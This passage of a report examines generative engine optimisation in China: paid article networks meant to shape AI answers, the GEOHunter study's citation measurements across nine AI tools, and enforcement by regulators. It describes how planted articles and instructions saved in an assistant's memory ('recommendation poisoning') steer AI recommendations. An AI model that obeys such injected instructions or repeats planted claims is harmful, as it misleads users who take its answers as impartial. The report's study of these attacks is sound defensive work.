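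The survey can't show how often chatbots give out fake numbers, because it combines them with search engines. In principle, all of the fake numbers could have come from ordinary search results. The survey also misses anyone who never realised a number was fake. Virgin Media O2 says it has dealt with customers who called such numbers and were scammed. That is better evidence that the fraud exists, but the company gives no count and doesn't separate the AI cases. It also uses the announcement to promote its own fraud protection.

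While studying paid articles on Chinese websites for *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 335 accounts whose titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They excluded them because they seemed to belong to a different operation, so the study doesn't show whether AI tools repeated the phone numbers.

### What GEO firms sell

Most companies that pay to appear in AI answers are selling something real. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a typical job in China. The GEO firm and its client choose which AI tools and questions to target. The firm turns the client's website, press releases and product details into articles, places them online, and asks the AI tools the same questions before and after. If a brand that was missing now appears with the right description, the firm considers the job more or less done.

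This test is easy for the firm to pass. Answers vary from day to day, so if the firm keeps asking, it will eventually get a screenshot it can show the client.

The cheapest articles cost about ten to a hundred yuan each, or up to roughly $14, according to National Business Daily's *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (2026). The Fudan researchers got 13 posts for that price. When the newspaper's reporter asked one seller how it could guarantee first place in an AI answer, the seller said only that it was in contact with some of the world's 500 largest companies.

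More expensive services target investors. An executive at a GEO firm told Caixin Global (2026) that before publishing their earnings, listed companies meet such firms to shape the answers investors will get from AI tools. The firms charge about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000) a quarter. They guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about the results will see the client's preferred version. Some also offer to plant damaging information about competitors.

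Defenders of GEO argue that it helps small firms. Wang Dingtao, who works for a digital industry association in Beijing, told the Beijing Youth Daily that lesser-known brands can't afford advertising on the big platforms, and that AI tools are unlikely to pick them up unaided. This is a fair point, because a good new product may never get a chance if AI tools recommend only well-known brands. But Wang also said that sellers of health products, therapy devices and cosmetics are among the keen buyers of GEO, because their profits are high and their industry standards immature. Customers find it especially hard to check claims about such products.

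In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), two competition lawyers at Nankai University, try to define where honest marketing ends. In their view, a company may publish true, checkable information about itself, and doing so repeatedly isn't in itself illegal. They would ask whether the content is true, whether readers can recognise it as advertising, and whether it misleads them. An invented ranking clearly fails this test, but it is harder to judge a set of articles that contain no obvious falsehood but repeat a product's strengths and omit its weaknesses until an AI tool gives a one-sided answer.

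### GEOHunter

Tang and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Georgia Tech, investigated who produces these articles and whether AI tools use them. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO firm. Two accounts published them, one on Bilibili, a Chinese video site that also hosts articles, and the other on the news platform 360kuai.

The researchers collected what those accounts had posted, picked out the names of other clients, and searched for those names to find more accounts. They then repeated the process with the new accounts. This works because an advertisement has to name its product, while ordinary people rarely write about the same obscure brand on the same day. An account counted as part of the network if it did at least one of three things:

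- promoted at least two clients
- shared a nearly identical title with another account promoting the same client
- posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts

By October, they had found 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by Baidu. They analysed 1,985 of these in detail and counted 466,357 promotional articles.

Both totals are estimates. The network may well be larger, since the researchers think they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach. But some of the accounts they counted may not belong to it. When a person checked 72 accounts, the rule had accepted five of the seven that looked like ordinary users. Only 11% of the articles named an identified client in the title, and software classified most of the rest. The two articles the researchers ordered are the only ones known to be paid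 for, and the method can't show that one company runs the whole network.

The articles mostly promoted ordinary products and services. Of those written for lesser-known clients, 36% promoted consumer goods, 17% health products, 14% financial services, 13% beauty and 13% education. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and other illicit trade. Ranked lists and similar buying advice grew from 16% of the articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI tools were adding web search.

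Hardly anyone follows these accounts. The median one on Bilibili had nine followers, although many used names that sounded like news outlets or experts. This makes sense if the articles are meant for search engines and AI tools, which can find posts even from accounts with few followers.

### Which AI tools cited the network

In October, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI tools for recommendations in nine categories that the network's articles targeted, such as liver pills and road bikes. They asked most tools each question three times and counted the cited pages in three ways. The strictest count includes only pages by accounts in the network. The middle count adds likely copies on other sites, and the broadest adds any page that mentions the client, including genuine news coverage.

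They then asked eight of the tools about 14 more clients. The last two columns show how often those answers named the client and how often they named a leading brand in the same category.

| AI tool | Pages by network accounts | With likely copies | With any page naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
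| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Across all nine tools, the share was 4.5% on the strictest count, 7.2% with likely copies and 20% on the broadest count. The researchers write that every tool cited pages attributable to the network, but for ChatGPT this is true only on the count that includes genuine coverage. They tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what ChatGPT users see now.

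The evidence is strongest for Baidu's Wenxin. More than a quarter of its citations in the first test went to Baijiahao. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts had published 1,185 promotional articles, many of them describing a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Gemini also repeated it, citing a Bilibili article from the network. AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

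The answers named the clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68% of the time. Nobody measured how often the tools named the clients before the campaigns began, so the campaigns may not explain the 52%, even though it seems high for little-known companies. The researchers also based the questions on the titles of the network's articles. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it, and 15% of the time when they didn't. This is consistent with the articles working, but a well-known client would produce the same pattern.

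Paying for more articles didn't seem to help. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in some categories, including exam preparation, but in no more than 17% in others, including cat food. The number of articles didn't explain the difference. This makes guarantees of 80% to 90% hard to believe.

When an official record contradicted the praise, the tools often cited it. Asked whether a stock advisory company was reliable, they mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers. But when the researchers asked which GEO firms were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one firm that the network promotes.

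Tang and colleagues recommend that AI tools treat articles from a coordinated group of accounts as one source. This would make the tools less susceptible to apparent agreement among sources, a weakness Chen and colleagues found in June. It would also catch campaigns that vary their wording, since the accounts would still post about the same client at the same time.

### Instructions saved in an assistant's memory

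China Media Project (2026) distinguishes recommendation poisoning from the mass publishing that Chinese media call AI poisoning. Some AI assistants save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. Recommendation poisoning gives such an assistant an instruction to remember a certain site or company as trustworthy. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may favour that site or company weeks later, when the user asks about something else.

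This is a lasting form of prompt injection. It affects only assistants that have received the instruction, while a planted page can reach anyone who asks a relevant question. But deleting the original web page wouldn't undo it, because the instruction is now saved in the user's account. The user would have to find and delete it there.

### What regulators have done

China has taken the most direct action, beginning on March 15 with the state broadcaster's annual consumer rights show. The show presented the Apollo-9, an invented smart wristband with "quantum-entanglement sensors". An industry insider used GEO software, sold openly online, to produce and spread more than a dozen articles about it. Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that within hours, two AI models were recommending it to people asking about wearable devices. This is more worrying than the hot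 dog result because the Apollo-9 was competing with plenty of real wristbands.

ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect its Qwen model's core reasoning. Alibaba's reply does not really address the problem, since a model that reasons well can still rely on a page that contains false information.

On April 30, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a four-month campaign against AI misuse. Its notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. It also criticises AI services that don't cross-check their sources or link to them. That puts some of the responsibility on AI companies, which can compare sources more easily than readers can.

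It is hard to tell how much of the campaign dealt with GEO. The Cyberspace Administration's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026) reports that the regulator had acted against 26,000 accounts and removed more than 1,300 AI products from sale by July, but gives no separate figures for GEO. Its September bulletin, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), doesn't mention GEO.

Tang and colleagues note that the bicycle brand's campaign largely abandoned rankings in the first days of September. Many of the new articles claimed to correct misleading rankings or AI answers, then gave the brand's "real" position. The paper suggests a connection with that month's bulletin, which it wrongly describes as naming GEO. Without that detail, the connection is weaker, and the timing could be a coincidence. Across the main Bilibili accounts, rankings fell from half of promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September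 2026. But the number of accounts posting each month didn't fall after the television exposure, so the network seems to have changed its headlines and kept posting.

Local regulators have fined at least two GEO firms. In June, Beijing's Chaoyang district fined Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (Yang, 2026) reports that the firm had given itself a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate, and spread these figures online to improve its position in AI answers. Inspectors also found six award plaques from unregistered organisations. The firm had bought the plaques for 2,400 yuan. Baifu apologised, but said the case concerned only its own publicity and hadn't harmed clients.

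In October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined another small firm the same amount, 50,000 yuan, for posting invented industry ratings to get its material cited by AI (ITHome, *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款*, 2026). Each fine is about what a listed company might pay for a quarter of GEO ahead of an earnings report. A fine of that size could hurt a small firm but is unlikely to deter a successful one.

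Cheng wrote in March that China had no specific regulations on GEO, but Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi argue that existing laws already cover fake rankings and scores. A regulator can punish those as false advertising without proving that an AI tool repeated them or that a customer believed them. It is harder to prove that a firm disrupted an AI service, because a wrong answer alone isn't enough proof. The law is less clear about campaigns that use accurate but selective claims.

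This approach penalises the person who publishes a false claim but may leave the claim in AI answers. Other sites may have copied it, so Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi argue that the firm should have to ask those sites for corrections. They also want regulators to repeat the AI tests over time.

Elsewhere, there are fewer signs of action aimed at planted answers. The American charges against Love and Chan are for ordinary wire fraud, and don't depend on whether AI repeated the lie. eWeek reports that Australia's competition regulator has made manipulative conduct in digital markets a priority for 2026–27, but responsibility for AI is divided among several agencies. The only enforcement against planted AI answers in Australia that eWeek describes is Google's spam policy, which doesn't impose fines or compensate the people misled.
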